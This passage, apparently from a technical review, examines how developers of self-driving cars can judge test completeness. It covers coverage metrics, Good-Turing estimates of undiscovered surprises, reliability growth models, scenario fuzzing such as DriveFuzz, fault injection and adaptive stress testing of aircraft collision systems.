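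Going from 64 to 128 clusters raised the requirement in the first column almost eightfold, although Hauer and colleagues had suggested that the number of categories makes no difference. This is probably because some of the 128 clusters are very rare. The training data contained 9,841 scenarios, so a cluster with only one of them would have a probability of about one in 9,800. By the rule of three, a database would need about 29,500 scenarios to be 95% sure of including that cluster, which is close to the figure in the table. The training data therefore has more than enough scenarios for 64 clusters but only a third of the number needed for 128. Using fewer clusters reduces the requirement but groups dissimilar scenes together, and Roßberg and colleagues know of no reliable metric for choosing the best number.

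The method also assumes that only one category is missing. If 50 were missing, each with a probability of one in 1,000, a database of 3,000 scenarios would have a 95% chance of containing any particular one but only about an 8% chance of containing all 50. Good-Turing estimation avoids having to guess how many are missing. The network also assigns every scene to the closest existing cluster, so it could record a new kind of scene as a familiar one, and the developer wouldn't notice that the list was incomplete.

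### The choice of categories decides the score

Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, show how much a score can vary when the driving stays the same. They recorded 100 five-minute runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with up to 200 cars in each. By studying the traffic from each car's point of view, they obtained 1,104 hours of driving, which they divided into 113,767 segments. They then described the segments by various sets of features and calculated what share of the possible combinations had occurred:

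| Features that define the categories | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and traffic signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing, in each environment | Over 90% |
| Other road users and manoeuvres | 72% |
| Roads and signs combined with other road users and manoeuvres | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features. Three yes-or-no features give eight combinations and ten give 1,024, so each added feature tends to lower the coverage score. A developer that describes its operational design domain (ODD) in detail could therefore report lower coverage than a rival that did the same test drives but described its ODD less carefully.

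A low score can still lead the developer to specific gaps, and acting on those is more useful than knowing the score. Schallau and colleagues measured 26% coverage. The 3,702 combinations that never occurred were too many to examine one by one, so the researchers looked for pairs of features that never appeared together, such as overtaking and a red light, or a yield sign and heavy traffic. The second pair was missing because the three maps had only one junction with a yield sign, on a small side road. The developer could add a busier junction with a yield sign to the simulation, or decide that the combination was too rare to matter.

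Weights add another choice. *WM-Cov* (2026) calculates coverage separately for several dimensions, such as road conditions and the behaviour of other vehicles, and also for pairs of dimensions, because failures often arise from combinations. It then merges the results:

coverage = α · (weighted average of single dimensions) + (1 − α) · (coverage of pairs)

The tester chooses α and the weights. Suppose a test suite covers 90% of the single dimensions and 40% of the pairs. Its score is 80% with α = 0.8 and 50% with α = 0.2.

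Basing the categories on real accidents would make them less arbitrary. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), a project of Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, uses a list of 95 types of conflict from a large US study of human drivers. People label short driving scenes, a vision-language model learns from these examples to label many more, and a smaller model learns to reproduce its labels with less computation. If several companies used the same list, their scores would at least cover the same categories. But a list of human conflicts may omit mistakes that only an automated car would make, and labelling errors would affect the score.

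Companies haven't settled what coverage score is high enough either. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine testing experts from nine companies in six countries. Some used coverage to decide whether to continue testing, but none described an established method for telling when coverage was sufficient. Engineering experience, time and budgets also influenced the decision. Research has concentrated on producing difficult tests. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reviews work on systems in which one network handles the whole driving task. It found 16 studies on generating critical scenarios and only one on whether testing was complete. The practitioners involved in the review still wanted to know what coverage to aim for and how it relates to safety.

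### Do tests with higher coverage find more faults?

Testing every cell helps more when the car behaves consistently within each one. Suppose a grid has 216 cells and one of them contains a defect. If every situation in that cell triggers the defect, one test per cell is certain to find it, while 216 tests spread randomly over the cells have a 63% chance. If only one situation in a hundred triggers it, both methods have about a 1% chance, so full coverage gives almost no advantage. The autopilots in Li and colleagues' tests behaved inconsistently, which suggests that the second case may be common.

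Coverage helps more when random tests rarely reach the faulty cell. If one random test in 10,000 reaches it, 216 random tests have a 2% chance of doing so. But the grid must also include the condition that triggers the defect. Foretellix gives the example of a cyclist who appears just after the switch to automated driving. Tests could fill every cell of a grid that records cyclists, weather and speed without including that case.

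Hawkins and Alexander tested whether tests with higher coverage find more faults. They built a simple simulation of a car that had to find a target in a network of roads with parked and moving vehicles, without crashing, leaving the road or crossing the centre line unnecessarily. They planted seven faults in the car's software. One halved the distance at which it could detect road markings, and another made it, when overtaking, look for obstacles only in the direction it was facing. They defined situations by three distances: from the start to the target, from the last junction to the target, and from the target to the nearest obstacle. They divided each distance into six levels, which gave 216 combinations, or cells.

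Their coverage-guided generator created 20,000 random maps and ran only those that filled an empty cell. Hawkins and Alexander gave a purely random generator the same computing time and ran every map once with each fault. They repeated the comparison five times, with these average results:

| | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | About 80% | 36% |
| Planted faults found at least once | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
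| Faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven | About 27% | About 20% |

Coverage more than doubled, but the number of faults found per map rose by only 12%. The biggest improvement was for the two faults that affected overtaking. The share of runs that found them was 16 percentage points higher with the guided method. Hawkins and Alexander think this is because the car is more likely to overtake on a long journey, and the guided method had to include long journeys to fill the grid. One of the three distances therefore happened to be related to what triggered these faults.

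In a second experiment, varying the effort produced coverage from 38% to 68%. Coverage correlated weakly with the percentage of runs that revealed a fault (r² = 0.17), accounting for only about 17% of the variation.

The experiment's design could have hidden a real benefit for three reasons. First, Hawkins and Alexander created 20 faults but used the seven that were easiest to trigger, so random testing had little trouble finding them. Second, the car's own software was immature, and about a third of runs included an accident even with no planted fault. The experiment would have counted these accidents as discoveries, so a planted fault that did nothing would have seemed to appear in about a third of the maps, and almost certainly in at least one of 170. Third, the r² figure concerns the percentage of runs that revealed a fault, and a broader set of tests could find more kinds of fault without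 changing that percentage. The result is therefore good evidence against a large benefit for easy faults in simple software, but weak evidence about rare faults in a mature system. Hawkins and Alexander expect coverage to help more in a mature system, but they did not test this.

A follow-up used a more realistic simulator but did not solve these problems. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) tested a car in CARLA at a T-junction with one other vehicle, in various weather conditions. Random and coverage-guided testing both produced 30 crashes in 100 runs before the researchers planted any faults. They then planted three faults, one at a time, in the software that detects other vehicles. Random testing produced 39, 24 and 10 additional crashes, and coverage-guided testing produced 28, 21 and 7. Differences of this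 size could easily be due to chance, and the paper describes the two methods as more or less equally able to find faults. It did find that coverage-guided testing gave a clearer picture of where the car had trouble, because it spread its runs more evenly across the 12 junction situations. Random testing tried some situations too few times to give reliable failure rates.

Neelofar and Aleti studied two existing sets of simulated tests, one with 28,964 scenarios for Baidu's Apollo and another with 5,639 for a lane-keeping system. They placed the scenarios on a two-dimensional map, arranged so that similar ones were close together and failed tests were separate from passed ones. They then took 30 samples of 2,500 scenarios from each set, with between 5% and 75% failed tests, and compared three metrics with the number of failures:

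- The area that all the tests occupied had a very low correlation with failures.
- Coverage, defined as that area's share of the whole area that possible tests could occupy, had a moderate correlation that was not statistically significant.
- The area in which failed tests predominated had a strong and significant correlation.

Neelofar and Aleti recommend the third metric, but it doesn't measure how thoroughly testers have searched. A tester can calculate it only after finding the failures, and it tends to grow as a sample includes more failures. It shows how varied the known failures are but doesn't indicate how many remain. They also counted failed scenarios as bugs, although thousands of failures can have the same cause. The coverage metric could in principle have shown that a test suite was too narrow before anyone knew the results, but it did not reliably indicate the number of failures.

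Testers may find more faults by concentrating on dangerous situations than by covering everything evenly. In *Targeting the Right Situations*, Proma (2026) planted five faults in a simulated drone that flies through mines. She used expert rules to give each situation a risk score based on conditions such as darkness and narrow tunnels, and tested only those that scored above 0.7. These tests detected the faults in 48 of 50 runs, compared with 12 of 50 for situations chosen at random from the whole range. The high-risk tests detected one fault in all ten of its runs, while random testing never detected it.

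The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Proma does not report how often the drone failed in the same high-risk situations without a planted fault, and in the earlier SCALOFT study the unaltered drone hit a bar when it flew in complete darkness. Some of the 48 detections could therefore be crashes that would have happened without the planted faults. Choosing tests by risk also relies on experts knowing which situations are dangerous, so an unexpected danger in a wide, well-lit tunnel would go untested.

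## Can the rate of new discoveries show what remains undiscovered?

Experts can choose tests only for dangers they know about, so developers also need a measure of the ones nobody has thought of. Koopman's *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) proposes tracking how often surprises occur during testing. If a test fleet encounters one every hour, the developer should expect about one an hour just after release. Hourly surprises are unlikely if the fleet has gone hundreds of thousands of hours without one.

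### The surprise arrival rate

Koopman separates surprises, which come from gaps in the requirements or the ODD description, from ordinary bugs, where the engineers knew what the car should do but built it wrongly. Koopman elsewhere asks what a car should do about a student whose T-shirt shows a large stop sign. The shirt would be a surprise if nobody had thought about signs on clothing, but if the requirements told the car to ignore such signs and a coding error made it stop, that would be a bug.

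Disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over or the system returns control, provide raw data, but engineers already understood the causes of many of them. Someone therefore has to analyse each incident before counting it as a surprise. A rising rate of surprises could mean either that the software has become worse at handling novelty or that the outside world has changed.

Before release, Koopman wants the rate at which surprises arrive to be acceptably low, since it will probably never reach zero. He also wants evidence that the car usually recognises that something has gone wrong and responds safely. He doesn't say what rate is acceptable, and a simple count of surprises doesn't show whether each one is new or the same few keep returning.

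### Software reliability growth models

Software engineers have spent decades trying to predict future discoveries from past ones. Their software reliability growth models fit a curve to the history of failures and extend it. A classic one, by Goel and Okumoto, assumes that testers find defects at a rate proportional to the number left:

m′(t) = b(a − m(t)), so m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here m(t) is the expected number of defects found by time t, a is the total number of defects, and b is the rate at which testing finds each one. If a is 100 and b is 0.1 per week, testers find about 63 defects in ten weeks and 86 in twenty, which leaves about 14 unfound.

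The answer depends heavily on the chosen curve. The Musa-Okumoto model is logarithmic and sets no upper limit on the number of defects. With m(t) = 39.8 · ln(1 + 0.388t), it gives the same totals as the Goel-Okumoto curve, 63 defects after ten weeks and 86 after twenty, so a developer in week 20 could hardly tell which curve was right. But by week 52, the Goel-Okumoto curve predicts one new defect every 18 weeks, while the Musa-Okumoto curve predicts almost three every four weeks.

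The models also make assumptions that may not suit a self-driving car. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) notes that they typically assume a finite number of defects, and that some assume every fix works and introduces no new defect. Koopman warns that retraining a car's neural network to handle an edge case may fail.

Growth models often forecast well but occasionally make large errors, and it is hard to know in advance which model will suit a project. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues therefore fitted several models to 51 months of Waymo disengagements, compared each model's earlier forecasts with what happened next, and used the errors to recalibrate later forecasts. They concluded that the models could help developers plan tests, but cautioned that fewer disengagements do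 not imply a safer car. As the software improves, safety drivers may trust it more and become slower to intervene.

*An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huynh, 2026) shows how a correctly calculated curve can still mislead. A curve fitted to 14 days of failures in an IBM program has no turning point within those days. Extending that curve to 21 days produces one shortly after day 14, although no new data support it. Huynh also tested a method for inferring the number of turning points in the underlying trend. The method gave a single answer for 22 of 200 simulated histories designed to be difficult, and 11 of those answers were wrong.

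### Good-Turing estimation

The Good-Turing method estimates the "missing mass", the total probability of all kinds of event that have not yet appeared. It does not require a choice of curve. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while breaking German Enigma ciphers during the Second World War.

Suppose a fleet drives n miles, each mile is an independent draw from the same traffic, and a mile contains at most one surprise. A surprise of kind i occurs with probability pᵢ per mile. The estimate follows in three steps:

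1. The probability that kind i appears in exactly one of the n miles is n · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1).
2. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen exactly once, E[f₁]. Dividing by n gives E[f₁]/n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1).
3. The factor (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1) is the probability that kind i has not appeared in n − 1 miles. The sum is therefore the expected missing mass after n − 1 miles, which is almost the same as after n.

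The estimate of the missing mass is therefore

f₁/n = kinds seen exactly once / observations

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, describe a more intuitive derivation. We leave out each mile in turn and check whether it contains a kind of surprise that appeared in no other mile. This gives f₁ new surprises in n attempts.

If 30 kinds of surprise have each appeared exactly once in a million miles, the estimated rate of new kinds is 30 per million miles, or about one every 33,000 miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would meet about three new kinds on its first day. The number of kinds that have appeared more than once doesn't affect the estimate, but how finely the developer divides surprises into kinds does. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) extends the method to events that are similar rather than identical.

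Repairs can distort the count. If engineers fix each kind of problem immediately and stop logging it, every kind will appear exactly once, and f₁/n will be the average rate of discovery since testing began. After a productive search, that rate would overstate what remains undiscovered. The developer can avoid this by continuing to log the situations that caused each problem after the car has learned to handle them.

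### Böhme's use of the estimate in software testing

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these methods to fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. He compared a fuzzer to an ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest. Each input corresponds to an insect, and its species might be the path it takes through the program or the error it triggers. The probability that the next input belongs to a new species measures how much the fuzzer has left to find.

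The rate of new discoveries can put an upper limit on the probability of an error even when a fuzzer has found none. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) treats an input that exposes an error as its own species, or kind of input. If no such input has appeared yet, the next input is at least as likely to belong to a new species as to expose an error. A developer of autonomous vehicles could apply the same method by sorting all traffic situations into kinds, but the limit would be well above the actual probability of an error if most new situations were harmless.

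Böhme also borrowed ecologists' methods for predicting further discoveries. Anne Chao's formula estimates the number of unseen species as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If the fleet with 30 kinds seen once also has 15 seen twice, it has about 30 kinds left to find. The missing mass after m more miles is then approximately

(f₁/n) · [nf₀/(nf₀ + f₁)]^(m+1)

where f₀ is the estimated number of unseen kinds. Another million miles would reduce the rate of new surprises from 30 to about 11 per million miles. This may be optimistic, because Chao's formula gives a lower bound on the number of unseen kinds, and a large number of very rare kinds would make the rate fall more slowly.

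To test the approach, Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. This is encouraging because AFL uses earlier results to choose later inputs instead of drawing each one independently. However, the evidence comes from programs that process millions of inputs, and road testing produces far fewer observations of each rare situation.

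### From fuzzers to users

A fuzzer may often trigger a defect that no user would ever encounter. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore applies the same ratio to people's use of software, in order to estimate the probability that a user will encounter a defect that testing missed. If the observations come from real users, nobody has to estimate the operational profile separately.

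They describe the ratio as an upper bound, because it treats every defect seen once as evidence of unseen ones. Some are common defects that happened to appear only once, so the ratio is slightly too high on average. But a developer has one sample and cannot rely on the average. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated a program with 20 equally common defects and compared the estimate with the true missing mass:

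| Observations | Average estimate | Average true value | Samples in which the estimate reached the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

With 25 observations, the supposed upper bound was too low in 47% of samples. For example, suppose testers have seen five defects once and ten defects twice. Dividing the five defects seen once by the 25 observations gives an estimate that unseen defects account for 20% of encounters, but the five of the 20 defects still missing account for 25%.

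The 89% at 100 observations is less reassuring than it looks because it comes almost entirely from samples with no defects left to find. In about 89% of samples, all 20 defects had appeared, so the true value was zero and the estimate could not fall below it. In the other 11%, at least one defect was missing, so the true value was at least 5%. The estimate could reach 5% only if at least five defects had appeared exactly once, but the average number that did so was about 0.6. The estimate must therefore have been too low in nearly all of these samples.

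The formula also gives zero whenever no defect has appeared exactly once. A defect that affects one trip in a million has a 37% chance of not appearing in a million trips. If it doesn't appear, and testers have seen every other defect at least twice, the estimate is zero even though a defect remains.

The ratio's meaning depends on what n counts. In the simulation, every observation is an encounter with a defect, and the probabilities of the 20 defects add up to 100%, so the result is the share of encounters that involve a new defect, not the share of users who meet one. Suppose a robotaxi service logs a million trips, 300 of which involve a defect, and 30 defects appear once. Dividing 30 by 300 gives a 10% chance that the next defect encountered will be new. Dividing 30 by a million gives a 0.003% chance that the next trip will involve a new defect. Both are valid, but a regulator who confused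 them would be wrong by a factor of more than 3,000.

The claim that the estimate automatically covers defects hidden behind other defects holds only if the first defect is itself undiscovered. In that case, the estimate covers them because users must get past the first defect to reach them, so they cannot affect more users than the first one blocks. But suppose a robotaxi pulls over at every construction zone because of a known defect that testers have seen hundreds of times. That defect does not count toward the number of defects seen once. When engineers fix it, the car will start driving through construction zones and may reveal defects that the estimate did not include.

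Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested the method only on simulated data. Public bug archives are unsuitable because people tend to report a defect only once, no matter how many users encounter it. The researchers recommend using data that devices record automatically. A robotaxi fleet could collect such data on every trip.

### Bounds that hold with high probability

To be useful for a single sample, an upper bound needs a margin for bad luck. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, give one that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the underlying distribution:

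missing mass ≤ f₁/n + (1 + √2) · √(ln(4/δ)/n)

The margin comes from limits on how far chance can move the result. Changing one observation can change f₁ by at most two, so f₁/n usually stays close to its average. A similar limit applies to how far the true missing mass can be from its average. The formula counts only "interesting" kinds, such as surprises, while n can include every mile driven, which removes the ambiguity about what n means.

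This guarantee comes with a very wide margin. For the fleet with 30 kinds seen once in a million miles, the 95% bound is about 5,080 new surprises per million miles, or one every 200 miles. Reducing the margin to 30 per million miles would take about 28 billion miles. With only 25 observations, the margin exceeds 100%, so the bound is uninformative.

Warren Esty published a much tighter approximation in 1983. When surprises are rare, the estimate's standard error is about √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n. With 30 kinds seen once (f₁) and 15 seen twice (f₂), this is 7.7 per million miles, and the 95% upper bound is about 43 per million. This is more useful than the guaranteed bound, but it is reliable only when at least a few dozen kinds have been seen once. If no kinds have been seen exactly once or twice, the estimate and its standard error are both zero. As a rough fix, the developer can then use the rule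 of three, which gives an upper bound of about three new surprises per million miles.

Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no method can estimate the missing mass to within a small percentage for every possible distribution, even with unlimited data. They constructed pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples even though the missing mass of one is 1.4 times that of the other. But Good-Turing estimation becomes accurate in percentage terms if the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning rare kinds are so numerous that their total probability stays large.

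### Heavy tails

The same heavy tail makes it very hard to remove the remaining risk. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines two fleets that each drive a billion test miles and meet a surprise every million miles on average. The first faces 100 kinds of surprise and the second faces 100,000. The lower rows of this table follow from the first two if all kinds are equally common:

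| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises met during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Different kinds met | 100 | About 995 |
| Kinds met exactly once | Probably none | About 990 |
| Good-Turing estimate | Close to zero | 0.99 per million miles |

Fleet A encounters each kind of surprise about ten times, and with luck its engineers fix them all. Fleet B encounters about 1% of its kinds, so fixing all of those increases the average distance between surprises only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. The number of surprises during testing is the same for both fleets. The Good-Turing estimate distinguishes them because it depends on how many surprises were repeats.

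*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a heavy-tailed distribution could defeat the strategy of simply driving, waiting for failures and fixing them. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) gives a related example. A developer who collects 100 million miles of road data will miss many kinds of event that each occur once in 100 million miles, and together those events may be common. If there are 50 such kinds, about 18 will be missing from the data, and the fleet will meet one of those 18 every 5.4 million miles on average. Koopman and Wagner accept that a developer may have to release a car before settling this uncertainty, but they would require good engineering and a reasonable expectation of safety before release, and a commitment to investigate near misses afterwards.

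The missing mass does not reveal whether the developer is more like A or B in the next stage of its search. An estimate of 30 per million miles could come from 15 unseen kinds that each occur twice per million miles, or from 30,000 kinds that each occur once per billion. Another two million miles would reveal nearly all of the 15 but hardly any of the 30,000. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, instead estimate how common the most frequent unseen kind could be. If there are K possible kinds, a simple 95% bound is

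ln(K/0.05)/n

With 1,000 possible kinds and a million miles, the bound is 9.9 per million miles, or once every 101,000 miles. A developer could keep testing until the bound fell below a chosen limit, but nobody knows how many kinds of surprise are possible. Colombi and colleagues proved that if the number of kinds is unlimited, no useful bound can be fixed before seeing the data, and they developed bounds that use the observed counts. In their simulations, the resulting stopping rules also coped well with false rare categories, which in driving data might be sensor glitches that reviewers log as new surprises.

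### Tests that are not random and a world that changes

Good-Turing estimation assumes the observations are independent draws from the traffic the car will meet. If engineers choose scenarios for their difficulty, f₁/n estimates the chance that the next scenario they choose will reveal something new. That may help them decide whether to keep using the same method, but it does not estimate the rate of new discoveries on public roads.

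Even in ordinary driving, miles are not independent. If a film crew closes a street and 40 robotaxis encounter it in one afternoon, a log may record 40 encounters, making film crews look familiar when the fleet has met only one. Film crews are then left out of f₁, the number of kinds of situation seen exactly once, which lowers the estimate of what remains undiscovered. Counting separate events instead of vehicles would correct this case, but reviewers would need consistent rules for deciding when one event ends and another begins.

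Annual events create a similar problem. Koopman lists Halloween, road races and the first day of school among the situations that affect driving in his area. A fleet could drive a million miles between April and August without encountering Halloween. The estimate, like a crash rate, also applies only to the mix of traffic in the log. If delivery robots appear on the streets next year, new kinds of surprises may become common without any earlier sign in the data.

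### Severity

A new surprise could be a harmless pause or a fatal crash. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that their estimate counts a crash on the sign-in screen the same as a cosmetic glitch, and suggest weighting defects by severity. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) defines a similarly weighted measure for machine learning, which multiplies the probability of each situation that the data cover poorly by a weight for its consequences.

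The Good-Turing derivation still works when each kind of surprise is weighted by severity. The developer adds up the weights of the kinds seen exactly once and divides by n, without guessing the severity of unseen kinds. Suppose experts judge that 27 of the 30 kinds seen once were harmless, while each of the other three had a 1% chance of killing someone. The weighted estimate for unseen kinds is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 deaths per million miles, or three per 100 million. That is almost three times the US rate for human drivers.

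However, the estimate rests on only three dangerous kinds, so chance alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 per 100 million miles. The experts' 1% is also a judgement, and changing it would change the answer proportionally. Weighting makes the estimate more relevant to safety but bases it on less data.

### Surprises that nobody notices

Developers have to look for surprises to count them. Koopman recommends investigating near misses and unexpected behaviour that seemed harmless, because staff who dismiss such events will report a falsely low rate of surprises. Requests for help from the cars can't replace these investigations because, as Koopman points out, machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so a car may misread a scene without asking for help. Similarly, Böhme notes that the statistical guarantee in fuzzing covers only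 errors that the testing tools can recognise.

Automatic detectors could help reviewers, but most existing ones look for unusual data and are poorly suited to cases where a system's behaviour changes while its data still look statistically normal. Banerjee and Gupta (2026) study such cases in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*. For example, worn brakes might change the relationship between brake pressure and deceleration while both stay within their usual ranges.

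Banerjee and Gupta built eight benchmarks whose test data contained unknown unknowns that were absent from the training data. Existing detectors did much worse on these once the researchers stopped using two common practices that inflate scores. One practice uses the correct answers to count missed anomalies as detected, and the other uses the test data to set the alarm threshold. With both practices, even untrained methods could match or beat the standard detectors. Banerjee and Gupta's own detector, SPIE-AD, recovers a mathematical model of how the system normally behaves and checks whether new data fit it. It outperformed the others on all eight benchmarks and on six other datasets.

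These unknown unknowns are only part of what Koopman means by surprises. A car that brakes smoothly for a stop sign on a T-shirt may follow its usual equations of motion, so a detector of this kind could miss the mistake. Better benchmark scores also do not show what share of real surprises a developer notices.

Capture-recapture, another method from ecology, offers a way to estimate that share. Two teams independently review the same driving logs. Suppose team A finds 40 surprises, team B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. B found half of A's surprises, so it probably found about half of all surprises, which suggests a total of

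40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams found 50, so they probably missed about ten. Software engineers have used the same calculation to estimate how many faults inspectors overlooked.

The estimate can be far too low if some surprises are much easier to notice than others. Suppose the logs contain 40 obvious surprises that both teams always find and 60 subtle ones that each team finds 10% of the time. Each team will find about 46, and about 41 will be on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 52, almost the same as the number already found, although about 49 surprises remain unnoticed. Both teams will also miss anything the car's sensors failed to record.

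## What does it prove when a determined search finds nothing?

Reviewers of driving logs can only find surprises that the fleet has already met. Developers also try to provoke failures, usually in simulation, by repeatedly changing a situation until the car does something unsafe. A good search of this kind can reveal in hours a defect that ordinary driving might not reveal for years. A search that finds nothing does not by itself show that the car is safe, because a weak search of a dangerous car would give the same result.

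### Fuzzing driving scenarios

The fuzzers that Böhme studied feed generated inputs to ordinary programs, and a scenario fuzzer does the same with traffic. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, tested Autoware and a simpler driving program from the CARLA simulator with a fuzzer called DriveFuzz. It works like this:

1. The fuzzer starts with a map, a starting point and a destination, in sunny weather and with no other traffic.
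2. It adds a vehicle, a pedestrian or a slippery puddle, then creates variants by changing details such as position, speed or weather.
3. It simulates each variant and checks for a collision, a traffic violation or an unexplained stop of more than 60 seconds.
4. If nothing went wrong, it scores how badly the car drove. Hard braking, hard acceleration, hard turns, skids and passing close to others all worsen the score.
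5. It keeps the variant with the worst driving, adds something else to it and repeats the process.

In a week, DriveFuzz found 18 bugs in Autoware, 13 in the CARLA program and three in the simulator itself. Each run took about 150 seconds, and the team ran four simulators at once, so a week allowed about 16,000 runs.

One of the Autoware bugs shows how small a failure region can be. The software treated the car as a point with no width, so when turning, the car could clip an obstacle that partly blocked the junction. In one test, this happened only if the obstacle stood between 14.6 and 15.26 metres from the car's starting position, so a tester who tried 14 metres and then 16 would have missed the collision.

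In six-hour runs on Autoware, the fuzzer found an average of 19 misbehaviours with the driving score and 10 without it. However, the 19 came from only three bugs, so the result doesn't show that scoring reveals more kinds of defect. The score also steers the search towards clumsy driving. Kim and colleagues give the example of a fake curved lane painted on a straight road. A car that followed it smoothly onto the pavement would earn a good score until it left the road, so the score wouldn't guide the fuzzer towards that scenario.

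Some of the crashes a fuzzer finds aren't caused by a defect in the car. Li and colleagues cite later analyses in which other road users were at fault in 10 of the 31 accidents generated by DriveFuzz, and in 151 of the 192 generated by an earlier tool, AV-Fuzzer. Hundreds of simulated crashes may therefore reveal few defects, and a developer who reports no crashes may have discarded real defects as someone else's fault.

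### Fault injection

Some failures begin inside the car, when a sensor, processor or program produces a wrong value. In fault injection, testers corrupt such values on purpose to see whether the rest of the system handles the error. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) injected faults into driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu in simulation. They listed 98,400 possible faults, each of which forced the output of one software module to an extreme value at a particular moment. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days, or about nine minutes each.

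To choose among them, the team built a statistical model of how the modules affect one another. The model predicted how the car would move after each fault, and from this the team calculated a safety margin:

δ = distance to the nearest obstacle − distance needed to stop

The selected faults changed the margin δ from positive to zero or negative. In one example, a car on a motorway has a margin of 20 metres until another vehicle changes lanes in front of it and cuts the margin to 2 metres. If the throttle command jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, the car crashes. The same error on an empty road might do no harm.

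In less than four hours, this method selected 561 faults, 460 of which caused a hazard when the team simulated them. They were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 moments the team examined. By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards.

This comparison probably overstates the benefit of choosing faults carefully. At least 460 of the 98,400 listed faults (0.47%) were hazardous. If the 5,000 random faults had come from the same list, about 23 should have caused a hazard, and the chance of none doing so would have been less than one in a billion. The random faults must therefore have been milder on average. They included single-bit errors in the graphics processor, and only 1.93% of these affected the car's driving commands.

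The result still shows that an empty search can mislead. Weeks of random injection made both systems look robust, although hundreds of dangerous faults existed. The guided search can miss faults too, because its model of the car's motion leaves out skidding, sloping roads and most traffic rules. If it had found nothing, that would have been little evidence against an error that makes the car skid.

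### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. A learning algorithm controls the chance events in a simulation, such as gusts of wind or a pilot's movements, and receives a reward that depends on the outcome:

- **If the system fails**, the algorithm receives a fixed reward, which is usually zero.
- **If the run ends without a failure**, it receives −d, where d is how far the system was from failing.
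- **At each step before the end**, it receives log(p), where p is the probability of the chance event it chose.

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the algorithm receives a larger reward for finding a failure when the sequence of events leading to it is more probable.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the method on a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots when two aircraft are about to collide. They ran 2,000 simulations of each of 100 encounters between aircraft. In 18 encounters, the algorithm found a sequence of events that brought the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. For the other 82, Lee and colleagues said they could not tell whether no such sequence existed or the search had missed it. The rule of three doesn't apply here, because the algorithm chose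 the events rather than drawing them at random from real air traffic.

They also used the method to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was due to replace. The algorithm searched 2,700 encounters for near-collisions that happened with one system but not the other. It found 28 that happened only with ACAS X, from ten encounters, and 39 only with TCAS, from 22 encounters. Random simulation also favoured ACAS X, which reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%. Using the same search and budget for both systems makes the comparison fairer, but the ratio of 28 to 39 doesn't measure their relative risk, because the algorithm was designed to find rare events.

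Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, compared four ways of searching for one kind of failure. They tested a program that calculates an aircraft's path between waypoints, and counted a failure when the length of a turn was wrong by more than 10 feet. Each method had 5,000 runs:

| Method | Failures | First failure |
|---|---|---|
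| Routes from a navigation database | 0 | None |
| Random waypoints | 5 | Run 128 |
| Cross-entropy method, which keeps adjusting the random choices towards failure | 24 | Run 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | Run 61 |

The program's developers normally tested it with routes from the database. Those routes produced no failures in 5,000 runs, although every other method found one within 250 runs. Many of the failures involved two identical waypoints in a row, which may almost never occur on real routes. The clean record was therefore poor evidence that the program had no defect, though it was reasonable evidence that the program worked on ordinary flights.

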